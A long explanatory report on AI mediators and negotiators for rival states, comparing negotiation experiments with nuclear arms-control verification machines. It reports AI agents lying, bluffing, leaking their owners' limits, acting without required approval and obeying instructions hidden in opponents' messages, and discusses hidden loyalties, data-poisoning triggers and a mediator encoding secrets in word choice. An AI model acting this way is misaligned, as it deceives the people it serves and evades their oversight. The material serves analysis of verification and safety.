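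Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some to cooperate without deceiving, some to deceive where it helped, and some to score as high as possible. After each match, each model could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Those told to deceive sometimes wrote code designed to mislead a reader, but they did not score much higher than their opponents.

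The long-run outcome depended on the game. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game of collecting coins on a grid, the pure score-maximisers always won. The programs also read each other's code less as the matches went on. The models had mostly switched to reacting to the opponent's earlier moves, which requires no access to code.

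### What each method takes for granted

In all these experiments, software enforced the rules perfectly. States would need a substitute for that software, and the substitute would differ by method.

| Method | What each side must be able to see | What someone must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| One shared agent | How the agent weighs the two sides' requests | Neither side acts behind the agent's back |
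| Delegation to a mediator | The mediator's rule, and that the running machine follows it | Neither side takes back a decision it has delegated |
| Contract with payments | Whether the other side cooperated | The defector pays |
| Programs that read each other | The exact program the other side will run | That program alone decides what the state does |
| Repeated play | What the other side did before | Nothing, but both must expect to meet again |

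Repeated play most closely resembles how states already behave, and it needs neither a mediator nor a court. In the CoopEval version, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a player that defected once gained 1 point but risked losing more in later rounds. That risk doesn't deter a player if a single betrayal can end the game. If B could sink A's fleet in a surprise attack, A would have no later round in which to punish it.

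Reading each other's code seems to suit separate negotiators best, because each state keeps its own system. But a government could show its rival a peaceful program and then give its navy different orders. The program commits the government only if the program itself controls the ships, so the rival would have to verify that control as well as the code. The government would also have to keep its secrets out of the program, since the rival will read it.

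### From simulated users to rival states

The users in *Worse Together* truthfully told the shared agent what they wanted, and much of its advantage came from having all the requests in one place. Rival governments would hold back or exaggerate, and the experiment does not show how much of the advantage would then remain. A dispute over a gas field involves both private information and doubt about whether agreements will hold. CoopEval tests commitment, but every player knows all the payoffs, while the Hörner model studies private information but assumes that agreements hold.

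The results in *Worse Together* are better evidence about a treaty among many states than about a bargain between A and B. Its teams had from 4 to 52 agents. The shared agent's lead with the AI budget was clearest in groups of 8 and 16, and some of the failures, such as agents that never act, seem much less likely when there are only two agents.

The weaknesses of the separate agents probably carry over from simulations to real negotiations between states more reliably than the strengths of the shared one. An agent that signs before reading its messages, or makes up a fact about another party, can cause trouble even if the government it represents isn't hostile, and rivalry would give it more reasons to behave this way.

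The simulated users had no reason to question whose interests the shared agent served, but ordinary users of real agents may already have one. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that agents controlled by large technology companies would increase surveillance and make it harder for people to leave their platforms, and argue for agents that each user controls. A state would similarly worry that a rival's intelligence service could control a shared agent.

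In the delegation game, how much this suspicion matters depends on how bad betrayal would be. Suppose B delegates, and A thinks there is a probability *p* that the mediator is secretly loyal to B and will cooperate for A while defecting for B. With the experiment's points, delegating gives A an average of 2(1 − *p*) and defecting gives it 1, so A should delegate if *p* is below one half. But the worst outcome in that game is 0 points, only 1 less than mutual defection. If betrayal meant losing a fleet, it might be worth −20. A should then delegate only if 2(1 − *p*) − 20*p* is more than 1, which requires *p* to be below about 4.5%.

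## AI mediators and AI negotiators working for people

Software played every user in those simulations, so no person could lose their temper, ignore good advice or end up with less money. Experiments with people allow some of this, although the stakes are small, such as a basketball jersey or a broken bicycle. These experiments cover both neutral mediators and separate negotiators, and further tests between AI agents show what can go wrong when each owner has their own agent.

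### An AI mediator in an angry dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, James Hale and Jonathan Gratch asked 164 people in the United States to play an online seller in a dispute with a buyer played by GPT-4o. The buyer has ordered a jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller has refused a refund because they think the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They could settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies, or either could walk away.

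Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each mattered. Settlements that earned more points gave the seller a larger bonus, up to $3, and sellers who walked away got no bonus.

Fifty-nine of the disputes had no mediator, 50 had a human mediator and 55 had an AI mediator. The human mediators were novices recruited online. For the AI mediator, GPT-5 mini read each message and decided whether to step in, and GPT-5 wrote the mediator's messages. Both human and AI mediators could see both sides' points.

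Talks failed in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one, but differences of this size could easily be chance. The mediators' behaviour differed more clearly. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. People tended to say that both sides would have to compromise, while the AI proposed specific packages. Negative emotion in the sellers' messages also fell after the AI spoke, from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and did not fall significantly after a human mediator spoke. (A language model scored the emotions. It agreed moderately well with human raters about anger and hardly at all about fear.)

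The points show why trade-offs matter. These are the AI buyer's values and the average values of the human sellers:

| Issue | Value to the buyer | Value to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 for a full refund | 39 for paying nothing |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 for keeping it | 30 for removing it |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 for removing it | 16 for keeping it |
| Apology from the other side | 13 | 15 |

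If the two sides agree on half the refund, leave both reviews up and skip the apologies, the buyer gets 28.5 + 14 = 42.5 points and the seller gets 19.5 + 16 = 35.5. If the seller instead pays the full refund and the buyer removes its review, the buyer gets 57 and the seller gets 30 + 16 = 46, so both do better.

### Who gained

Hale and Gratch found that the AI's advantage over human mediators was largest when the two sides' priorities differed most, which is when such trades are available. The effect on the two sides' combined points narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gain was significant for sellers but not for buyers, though the two estimates were fairly close, so this doesn't prove that the AI favoured sellers. The analysis also compares the AI only with novice mediators, so it doesn't show whether the AI created more value than having no mediator.

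Even a clear increase in the total would be little evidence that a deal is fair. In the jersey example, suppose the seller also removes its review. The buyer's score rises from 57 to 73 and the seller's falls from 46 to 30, which is less than the seller got from the crude compromise. The total, calculated from the unrounded averages, still rises by 0.3 of a point. A mediator designed to maximise the total would therefore propose this deal, and a seller who saw only the higher total might not realise that its own score had fallen.

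The file a mediator works from may also go out of date. When the sellers restated their priorities after the dispute, their answers correlated only moderately (0.58) with their earlier ones. A ministry's priorities could shift in the same way during months of talks.

### Parties that do not want to move

A government may decide before talks begin to concede nothing, whereas a seller who wants a bonus has a reason to settle. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested AI mediators on parties with several different attitudes, using six teaching cases from Harvard Law School. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties. GPT-4.1 mediated with either simple general instructions or a method for spotting misunderstandings, anger and faulty reasoning and choosing how to respond. The table shows how many percentage points the parties' agreement score rose between the start and end of the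 talks.

| The parties' attitude | No mediator | General mediator | Mediator with the special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set attitude | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The general mediator achieved almost nothing with competing parties. The special method helped, but these parties still moved less than half as far as accommodating parties did with the same mediator. They often rejected even very good suggestions because their positions were fixed. When parties preferred to settle the easy topics first, both mediators did worse than no mediator, perhaps because they interrupted progress already under way.

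An intervention's quality by the researchers' standards had almost no correlation with later changes in the agreement score, which often fell after a high-quality intervention. Liu and colleagues suggest that bringing a hidden disagreement into the open can help in the long run. This is plausible, but their scores can't confirm it. The agreement score also counts tone and willingness to compromise, so two governments could raise it by being polite without giving up any gas.

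### Adviser, coach or delegate

If each side has its own AI, people must decide how much of the bargaining to hand over to it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied this with 243 people in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours and privately knew what each colour was worth to them. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, which the other two could accept or decline. Because the players valued the colours differently, a swap could benefit both traders.

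Each group played three games, with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in each:

- The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore.
- The coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

Players could refuse the help on any turn, and their rivals couldn't see whether they had used it. The researchers compared the results with those of earlier groups that played without AI and achieved 53.7% of the possible gains.

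| Help available | Change in the share of possible gains | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% |

The other 21% wanted no AI. Only the delegate had a statistically significant effect, and that effect is no longer significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help.

The researchers' explanation is that people filtered out the benefit of the AI's help. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Coached players revised their offers in about 30% of cases, and when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, they stuck to their first answer 96% of the time. But this can't fully explain the result, because accepted offers made with the adviser's help created about as much value as the delegate's.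 The larger difference was in the offers people made by hand, which were worth more in delegate games than in adviser games. Time pressure may also have mattered, since players had 60 seconds to make a proposal and spent about 10 of them waiting for the AI.

It is uncertain whether the delegate also helped people who did not use it. In games where it was available, players who never used it to make an offer earned 21.6% more than players in the earlier all-human games. The delegates' good offers may have benefited everyone, but players chose for themselves whether to use the AI, so the best bargainers may have declined it. The increase is also not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and comparable players in the adviser games gained nothing, although those games had just as many successful AI-assisted offers. There is no sign that the delegates exploited people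 who bargained by hand, since those people earned slightly more than the delegates' users did.

Like the players, a foreign ministry would probably choose the adviser. It would have a better reason to, because ministers have to answer for a treaty, while the players had only bonuses averaging $4.50 at stake. Ministers are therefore unlikely to give up their veto for a gain that may not be real.

### What a weaker AI costs its owner

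Everyone in the chip game had the same AI, but rival states would not. In December 2025, Anthropic tested unequal agents in a market for its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 people told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then made every deal without consulting them. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets.

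In one sale, an Opus agent asked for $75 for a broken folding bike. The buyer's agent pointed to the worn parts and offered $55, and they settled on $65. When Haiku, a weaker model, sold the same bike to the same buyer, it got only $38. A price can look reasonable even when one side has lost most of its benefit from the deal. Suppose the owner would have accepted anything above $30. Haiku's price was 42% lower, but the owner's gain fell by 77%, from $35 to $8.

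Anthropic chose the bike as an illustration, and the average effect was smaller. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. If two Opus agents would trade an item at $20, which was about the average price, these estimates give:

| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $20.00 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.32 |
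| Opus | Haiku | $22.45 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.77 |

Two weak agents reach almost the same price as two strong ones. The damage comes from the gap between them.

The owners did not notice the gap. They rated Haiku's deals as fair as Opus's, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. Governments would study a treaty more carefully than employees study the price of a bike. But a government doesn't know the least its rival would have accepted, so it can't easily tell what a better negotiator would have won.

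*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when older models bargained over electronics, vehicles and property. The baseline was a pair of DeepSeek-R1 agents. When a weaker model replaced the seller, the price fell by 7–14%. The seller's costs stayed the same, so its profit would have fallen by an even larger percentage. When a weaker model replaced the buyer, the price rose by 1–2%.

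General capability is only part of what makes a good negotiator. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, simulated talks over supply contracts and found that a model's maker was a more reliable predictor of who would gain than its capability ranking. The division of gains depended most on how patient the owner told the agent to be, so a state with a weaker AI might partly make up for the disadvantage by telling it to wait. However, delay destroyed 21–34% of the possible gains. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but they took about three rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Tone may matter less than patience, since Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling agents to bargain aggressively.

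A weaker state can also protect what it already has by refusing requests. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one agent tried to persuade another to hand over something it held. After the researchers removed the agents most likely to exaggerate the difference, the holder's identity explained 22% of the variation in how much was handed over, and the requester's identity explained only 4%. Holders that refused the opening request lost the least. Refusing is less useful to a state that needs a deal, because it brings the state closer to the disagreement outcome.

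### Bluffing and lying

AI negotiators often mislead each other, even when nobody tells them to. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in business-school negotiations and used a language model to identify lies. The lie rate was about 11% for Grok 4, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude's rate was 23% when the negotiation covered several issues and 50% when it covered only price. With only a price to discuss, an agent has to rely on claims about costs or other offers, which its opponent can't check. Talks only about each state's share of the gas might therefore involve more bluffing than talks that also covered fishing, pipelines and patrols.

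Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the gains, about 2 percentage points for a typical difference between two models. Other work suggests that this advantage is unreliable. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), agents negotiated over groceries, with one agent knowing both sides' limits and the other knowing only its own. The informed agents of all five models scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on an honesty scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4, which mostly meant that they misled the other side without quite lying. But they ended up with less than the uninformed agents. With Claude Opus 4.7 on both sides, an informed seller got 28% of the available gain and the uninformed buyer got 69%. The informed agents seem to have conceded too much when the uninformed agents opened with ambitious demands.

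Training can remove that mistake, so no state should count on its rival's AI making it. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model to maximise its own profit, it won better prices and became less honest. One trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid. When the same trained model played both sides, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14% of the total available. Governments would want negotiators that win, so results from commercial models without such training may understate these problems.

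For rival states, lies about what each will do next are more dangerous. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a simulated group game announced whether and whom they would attack, then chose their moves. Their moves contradicted 44% of the announcements when the agents had no permission to lie and 65% when they did. Permission doubled the rate at which an agent named one target and attacked another, from 17% to 34%. Some of the contradictions may have been changes of plan, but a state that had relied on the announcement would be harmed either way.

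### Leaks and broken instructions

A person's own AI negotiator can also harm them by telling the truth. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* gives the example of a woman selling a car who tells her agent to keep her $12,000 minimum secret. When a buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, the agent reveals it, then accepts the buyer's offer of $11,500. In tests on new cases, the models that were better at following their owners' legitimate requests revealed a private limit in 9% of conversations. Other models almost never leaked anything, but they refused legitimate requests in 82% of conversations.

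In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much an owner can lose when its agent reveals the owner's limit. The test used a scripted opponent that offers exactly that limit once it learns it. A simple rule-based program won 70% of the gain available to a faithful agent. Adding one sentence that revealed the limit cut this to zero. Liu then tested 17 AI models and found that 48% of the agreements they reached broke at least one duty to the owner. The table compares these results with those for other limits and instructions, and gives the range across models.

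| Study | What the agent did | How often |
|---|---|---|
| *The Automated but Risky Game* | Paid more than the budget | 0.4–11.8% |
| *The Automated but Risky Game* | Sold below cost | 0.3–7.9% |
| *PieArena* | Accepted a deal worse than walking away | 0–5% |
| *Faithful Delegates?* | Revealed the owner's limit | 2–80% |
| *Faithful Delegates?* | Agreed or shared a document without required approval | 2–23% |
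| *Faithful Delegates?* | Obeyed an instruction hidden in the opponent's message | 5–57% |

Agents respected a simple price limit much more reliably than they kept it secret. A government could guard against a bad price by requiring a minister to sign every deal, but that wouldn't undo a leak of confidential information.

The highest rates probably overstate the danger from the best current systems. Liu tested only models that anyone can download, with their step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low. The scripted opponent was also harsher than today's AI agents, which often fail to use a limit they know, as in the grocery talks. But a rival's intelligence service would put far more effort into its hidden instructions than went into the test script.

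### The consequence for unequal states

In the main gas field example, the field is worth 100, and two equally strong states, A and B, each expect 35 from war. Two equally good negotiators might agree on 50 each, so both states would gain 15 from making peace. If B's better AI moves the split to 45–55, A gets 10% less gas but loses a third of that gain. With separate negotiators, the treaty thus favors the state with the better AI for as long as it lasts, even if A's AI later catches up.

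A shared mediator removes this gap because the same system works for both governments, but it doesn't make them equally powerful. If A is strong enough to expect 70 from war and B is so weak that it expects nothing, a mediator that divides the remaining 30 equally will propose 85–15. B could refuse only by choosing a war it would lose. Separate negotiators would start from the same 70 and 0, but any difference in their skill would also affect the split.

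Even with a neutral mediator, the government with the better private AI could regain some of its technological advantage by finding lies that benefit it more easily and inspecting the mediator more thoroughly.

The two states could instead keep separate negotiators but use copies of the same model. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, when copies bargained and each knew only its own limit, three of the five models split the gains almost evenly. With the other two, GPT-5.5 and a small Qwen model, the seller got 56% and 60% of the gains. This would remove most of the gap and let A keep its file private. But either government could secretly improve its own copy, so the two would again have to inspect each other's systems.

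## Shared machines in nuclear arms control and what they say about checking an AI

Two governments inspecting each other's AI, or an AI they share, would face a problem that nuclear engineers have worked on since about 1990. An inspector wants to know whether a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead. The host, the state that owns the warhead, will not allow an ordinary measurement because a warhead's radiation reveals details of its design. The engineers' solution is an information barrier, equipment that measures the secret object and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

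An information barrier, like the mediator in the Hörner model, takes in confidential facts and gives out a short answer that both sides have to rely on. It contains no AI and settles no disputes, but rival states have built one together.

### The machine that Russia and the United States built

In 1996 Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, began the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to be able to confirm that plutonium and uranium from surplus weapons never went back into new ones. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) explains that ordinary inspections were unsuitable because the three parties considered every measurement method they could find and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

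They therefore agreed on three yes-or-no questions about plutonium, and never got as far as uranium. Russian scientists in Sarov built a prototype called the AVNG, and *AVNG system objectives and concept* gives its thresholds:

- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is it weapons-grade, with less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239?
- Does it weigh more than 2 kilograms?

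One detector measures gamma rays, which identify plutonium and its mix of isotopes. Another counts neutrons to help work out the mass. The machine shows the result of each test as a green or red light, and it shuts down if anyone opens it. Its three lights can show only eight patterns, so an inspector who sees nothing else learns very little about the object inside.

### What each side has to be sure of

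The host must be sure that no secret can leak, even if the machine breaks down, and the inspector must be sure that the lights show what the detectors found. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) wrote that after thirty years of research no system had met both demands.

The two demands conflict because the host wants to seal the electronics and the inspector wants to look inside them. The electronics might contain a hidden switch, which the host could use to force a green light for a fake warhead and keep the real one. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) points out that the information barrier protects such a switch because it blocks the inspector's view of the data that would expose the fraud.

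Whichever side supplies the machine, the other has reason to distrust it. Glaser told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a state which owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can get a green light whenever it wants one. If the IAEA supplied the machine, the host would suspect that it was a spying device. Mayhew (2021) writes in *Verification Is Possible* that the host could then examine the machine by secret methods, and might reject it without giving a reason or returning it. If the host accepted the machine, the agency would still have to check that nobody had tampered with it during the examination. Each side wants to be the last to handle the machine before it goes into use.

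The AVNG's designers gave it a second, open mode to reassure the inspectors. *AVNG system demonstration* explains that the machine then displays all its data, but only for plutonium that is not secret. A joint American and Russian audience watched both modes in Sarov in June 2009. Such a demonstration could expose a faulty detector, but it could miss a switch that the host leaves off until it has something to hide.

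### Designing the machine together

Joint design lets both sides question every part before anyone builds it. In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, Luke (2010), writing from an American weapons laboratory, reports that the Russian and American experts at first met twice a year, held monthly calls and emailed each other freely. He concludes that adversaries can design such a machine together, but that this project took much too long, partly because so many of the staff changed.

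Luke also thinks the narrow task helped the project. The two sides had already agreed on three measurements, and he thinks they could not design a general measurement system together. An AI mediator that can discuss any aspect of a dispute is a very general system, so building one jointly would be much harder than building the AVNG.

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began a similar collaboration in 2007. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a portable, battery-powered information barrier that checks whether plutonium is weapons-grade. The partners tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. They also wrote its software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in instructions much closer to those the processor runs, to see which version would be easier to check. They stress that the device is a research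 tool and that using it in a real inspection would be difficult.

One difficulty arose in their 2010 exercise at a British weapons site, where Norwegians played inspectors from a fictional country. For security reasons, their British hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the warhead container was made. The inspectors could not tell how someone might fool the radiation detector in that setting, so they never worked out a suitable way to use it. For an AI mediator, the setting would include its data feeds, its network connections and everyone with access to the room.

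Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, which concerns the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence. Two states may trust each other very little and still be confident that they would notice cheating. An AI design that requires only this kind of confidence is much easier for rivals to accept.

### A processor from the 1970s

Most of the early machines were too complicated for this purpose. Kütt and Glaser describe one that used five computers and another that ran Windows XP. They built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Outsiders have photographed the chip and worked out its complete circuit. Its designers are very unlikely to have planned to rig a warhead inspection forty years later, and the chip has little room to hide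 a malicious function.

The machine compares the object in the container with a template, which is a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. (The inspector could pick that warhead at random from those mounted on missiles.) It records about 262,000 gamma rays and sorts them into 12 energy bands. If M is the count in a band and T is the template's count for the same band, the machine works out

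(M − T)² / T

for each band and adds up the 12 results. A low total means that the object matches the template. The two states would negotiate how high the total could go before the object failed.

Kütt and Glaser tested the machine with a cobalt source as the genuine object and the same source with a little caesium added as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the totals clearly differed. A measurement takes two to three minutes at the radiation levels they expect in an inspection. But these were weak laboratory sources, and nobody was trying to imitate the template. The cards that connect the detector to the computer are new, so both sides would have to check them. The machine also has to store the template, which is secret.

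No modern language model could run on such a computer, but the mediator in the Hörner model could, because its program is only a short table of odds and a random draw.

### Ten copies, one of them altered

Random selection can avoid the argument over who handles the machine last. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a procedure in which the two sides design the machine together and the host checks several copies for leaks. The inspector then picks one copy at random for the inspection and takes one or more of the others home to dismantle. Both sides seal the spares, then test the chosen copy together and use it. The host has approved every copy, so it has no reason to fear the inspector's choice. But it does not know which copies the inspector will dismantle, so it risks exposure if it has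 altered any of them.

Suppose the host supplies ten copies and hides a switch in one. The inspector dismantles five at random and uses one of the other five. The altered copy is among the dismantled ones half the time. Otherwise, there is a one-in-five chance that the inspector uses it, so the fraud succeeds 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the time. In the remaining 40% of cases, the altered copy is an unused spare.

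Dismantling does not reduce that 10%, since picking one machine in ten at random would give the same figure. Its value is that the host now has an even chance of being caught. It also prevents the host from improving its odds by altering more copies:

| Altered copies out of ten | Inspector finds at least one | Inspector finds none and uses an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
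| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

These figures assume that the inspector would recognise a hidden switch on seeing it, and that nobody can swap the copies after the draw. *Random selection as a confidence building tool*, also from Los Alamos, warns that the method is often treated as a cure-all, although it works only if the inspector has kept track of both sets of machines without a break. The dismantled copies must also never have measured a secret object, because the host would not let them leave the country if they had.

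The method would be less useful for AI software. If a developer trains a hidden loyalty into a model, every copy has it, so picking one at random gives no protection. Random selection could still help to find altered hardware. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips with a security processor that can prove to other states what the chip has been doing. They suggest thorough tests on one finished device in every thousand. If a state had slipped 1,000 altered devices into the supply, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. That might deter a state from secretly training a large model on altered chips. But a spy might need only one altered device inside the shared mediator, and the tests would have a 0.1% chance of catching it.

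Aarne and Petrie also consider a design for states that cannot agree on a single processor. Each of two rival blocs would supply its own, and the device would lock if the two gave different outputs. Neither bloc could then falsify a result alone. But if a shared mediator used this design, either state could stop the talks by making its processor give a different output.

### Why the machines saw little use

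The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, before its machine was ready. Mayhew considers the loss of political support in Washington and Moscow the biggest obstacle. The two governments had also disagreed about what to inspect. The Americans wanted to submit the plutonium cores of their weapons whole, while the Russians planned to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. The scientists carried on and had a working prototype by 2009, but the IAEA would still have needed to confirm that the machine gave true results, and there was no agreement under which to use it.

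The treaties that did take effect needed much less. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) notes that they have mostly limited missiles, bombers and other delivery systems, which are large and relatively easy to count. New START, the last such treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It allowed inspectors only simple neutron counters, which the host could partly dismantle beforehand during an eight-hour examination.

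Work continues, but it is still far from being used on real warheads. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, describes a workshop with a tabletop exercise on verifying warheads. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes another new information barrier design.

This history is only moderately bad news for a shared AI. Russian and American experts took more than a decade to produce a prototype with three lights, and a mediator would be far more complicated. If two governments waited for a crisis before starting work on one, it would probably not be ready in time. But the history does not prove that rivals can never trust one machine, since no treaty ever required them to.

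### Shared data and separate judgements

Arms control has had more success with arrangements in which each state draws its own conclusions. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, a network of about 300 stations and laboratories detects tremors, underwater and very low-pitched sounds, and radioactive particles and gases in the air. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network is already working. An international centre in Vienna collects and analyses the data, then sends both the data and the analysis to the member states. The treaty leaves it to each state, not the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

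In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had carried out a nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Seismic records from several countries placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site, and the suspicion faded. Each state's own experts could study the same records, so no state had to take another's word for this. Records from a single rigged station would also have conflicted with those from nearby stations.

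States can share these data because an earthquake recording reveals few secrets. An AI agreement could have states share any data that are not confidential in the same way. In the gas field dispute, meters on the pipelines could send their readings to both governments at once, and each government could have its own AI check them for signs of cheating, so the two would not need a shared AI to interpret the readings.

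States do not share instruments when they use national technical means, such as spy satellites and other equipment that a state operates from outside its rival's territory. In their arms treaties of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means. A state can also make its actions easier for the other side to check. Mobility Engineering's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb* describes how the United States cut the wings off B-52 bombers under a later treaty and left them in the Arizona desert, where Russia could see them. This approach is close to using separate negotiators, since each state relies on equipment that only it controls. However, it misses whatever is out of sight, so engineers turned to the information barrier to check warheads in storage.

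### What each AI design leaves to check

| What someone must check | Shared mediator | Separate negotiators |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and methods | Both states, for the same system | Each state, for its own system |
| Hidden loyalty | Both states, each suspecting the other and the developer | Each state, mainly for foreign tampering |
| Which copy is running | Both states, on hardware the rival can also reach | Each state, on its own hardware |
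| Leaks | Both states, including leaks through the wording of proposals | Each state, mainly in messages to the rival's AI |
| Updates | Both states, before every change | Each state, for its own system |
| Truth of the rival's claims | The mediator, if it has independent evidence | Each state, with its own intelligence |
| Compliance with the deal | Both states | Both states |

A state can test its own negotiator at home with no rival present, so it needs no information barrier. It can show the system real secrets, examine its inner workings, run thousands of practice talks and retrain it. These freedoms do not help with the last two rows, because even a perfectly loyal negotiator cannot show that B has told the truth or that B is pumping only its share of the gas.

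Leaks would be much harder to stop in a shared mediator than in the AVNG, which had three lights. A proposal several pages long gives a rigged mediator many ways to pass on a secret. Suppose it chooses between "shall" and "will" in ten places. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, enough to tell B which of a thousand squares of sea contains A's submarine. The text would look normal to A. The two states could guard against this by limiting the mediator to a short list of standard proposals, but then it could not draft the detailed packages that make AI mediation attractive.

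Inspectors would also lack a reliable standard for a fair answer. For the Trilateral machine, Shea describes plans for plutonium samples that should pass or fail every test, so that the agency could check whether the lights were right. No such sample exists for fairness in a territorial dispute. The closest substitute is to give the mediator the same case twice, swapping the two states' names and files the second time, and check whether the proposed shares also swap. This could expose a crude bias, but a model might still recognise which state is which from its coastline or its diplomats' writing style.

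### The right copy can still behave badly

Confirming that two copies of a model are identical is the easier part. A model is a very large file of numbers, and a standard calculation called a hash turns the file into a short fingerprint. Changing even one number will almost certainly change the fingerprint. But inspectors can't rely on the fingerprint the computer reports. Tolk (2007) points out in *Cryptography for Information Barriers* that a compromised computer will display whatever they expect to see. He proposes mixing a key into the calculation and comparing the result with that of a trusted machine. The inspectors would choose a new key each time so that nobody could prepare the answer in advance. They would still have to make sure that the computer wasn't keeping a clean copy for inspections while running a different one.

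Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss how to confirm that the model a state tests is the one its rival later uses. Some AI chips can run a model in a protected area that accepts only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions to be available soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state. They also note that the science of testing AI is still at an early stage. The states could therefore prove they were using the right model without knowing how it would behave.

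National slant is one reason for concern. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups found that language models often describe political leaders and international disputes in ways that favour the country where their developer is based. The same model may also give different answers in different languages. Most of this slant probably comes from the training texts and from rules about what the model may discuss. It is fairly easy to detect, since anyone can ask a model the questions. But slanted answers to political questions do not prove that a model would divide a gas field unfairly, and few studies have tested that directly.

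Even a model without any slant may look partisan because of who made it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent company. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A private company that offers to build a neutral mediator might meet the same suspicion.

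A hidden loyalty is much harder to find than ordinary slant because someone has tried to conceal it. To measure how well audits work, researchers train a secret tendency into a model and challenge people or AI agents to discover it. In tests from 2025 and 2026, auditors often succeeded when they could search the training data or study the model's inner workings, and did worse when they could only talk to it. Their success also depended heavily on how the tendency was trained in, and models further trained to deny it were harder to expose. In theory, if certain cryptographic problems are hard to solve, a developer can plant a trigger that no practical amount of outside testing will reveal.

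In these experiments, the auditors usually knew or suspected that something was hidden, and the people hiding it were researchers with modest budgets. An intelligence service could spend years on one model. On the other hand, two governments that trained a mediator together could give their auditors every document and record, more access than most outside auditors get. The auditors would need that access, because in 2025 experiments a few hundred planted documents could teach models of very different sizes a simple hidden trigger.

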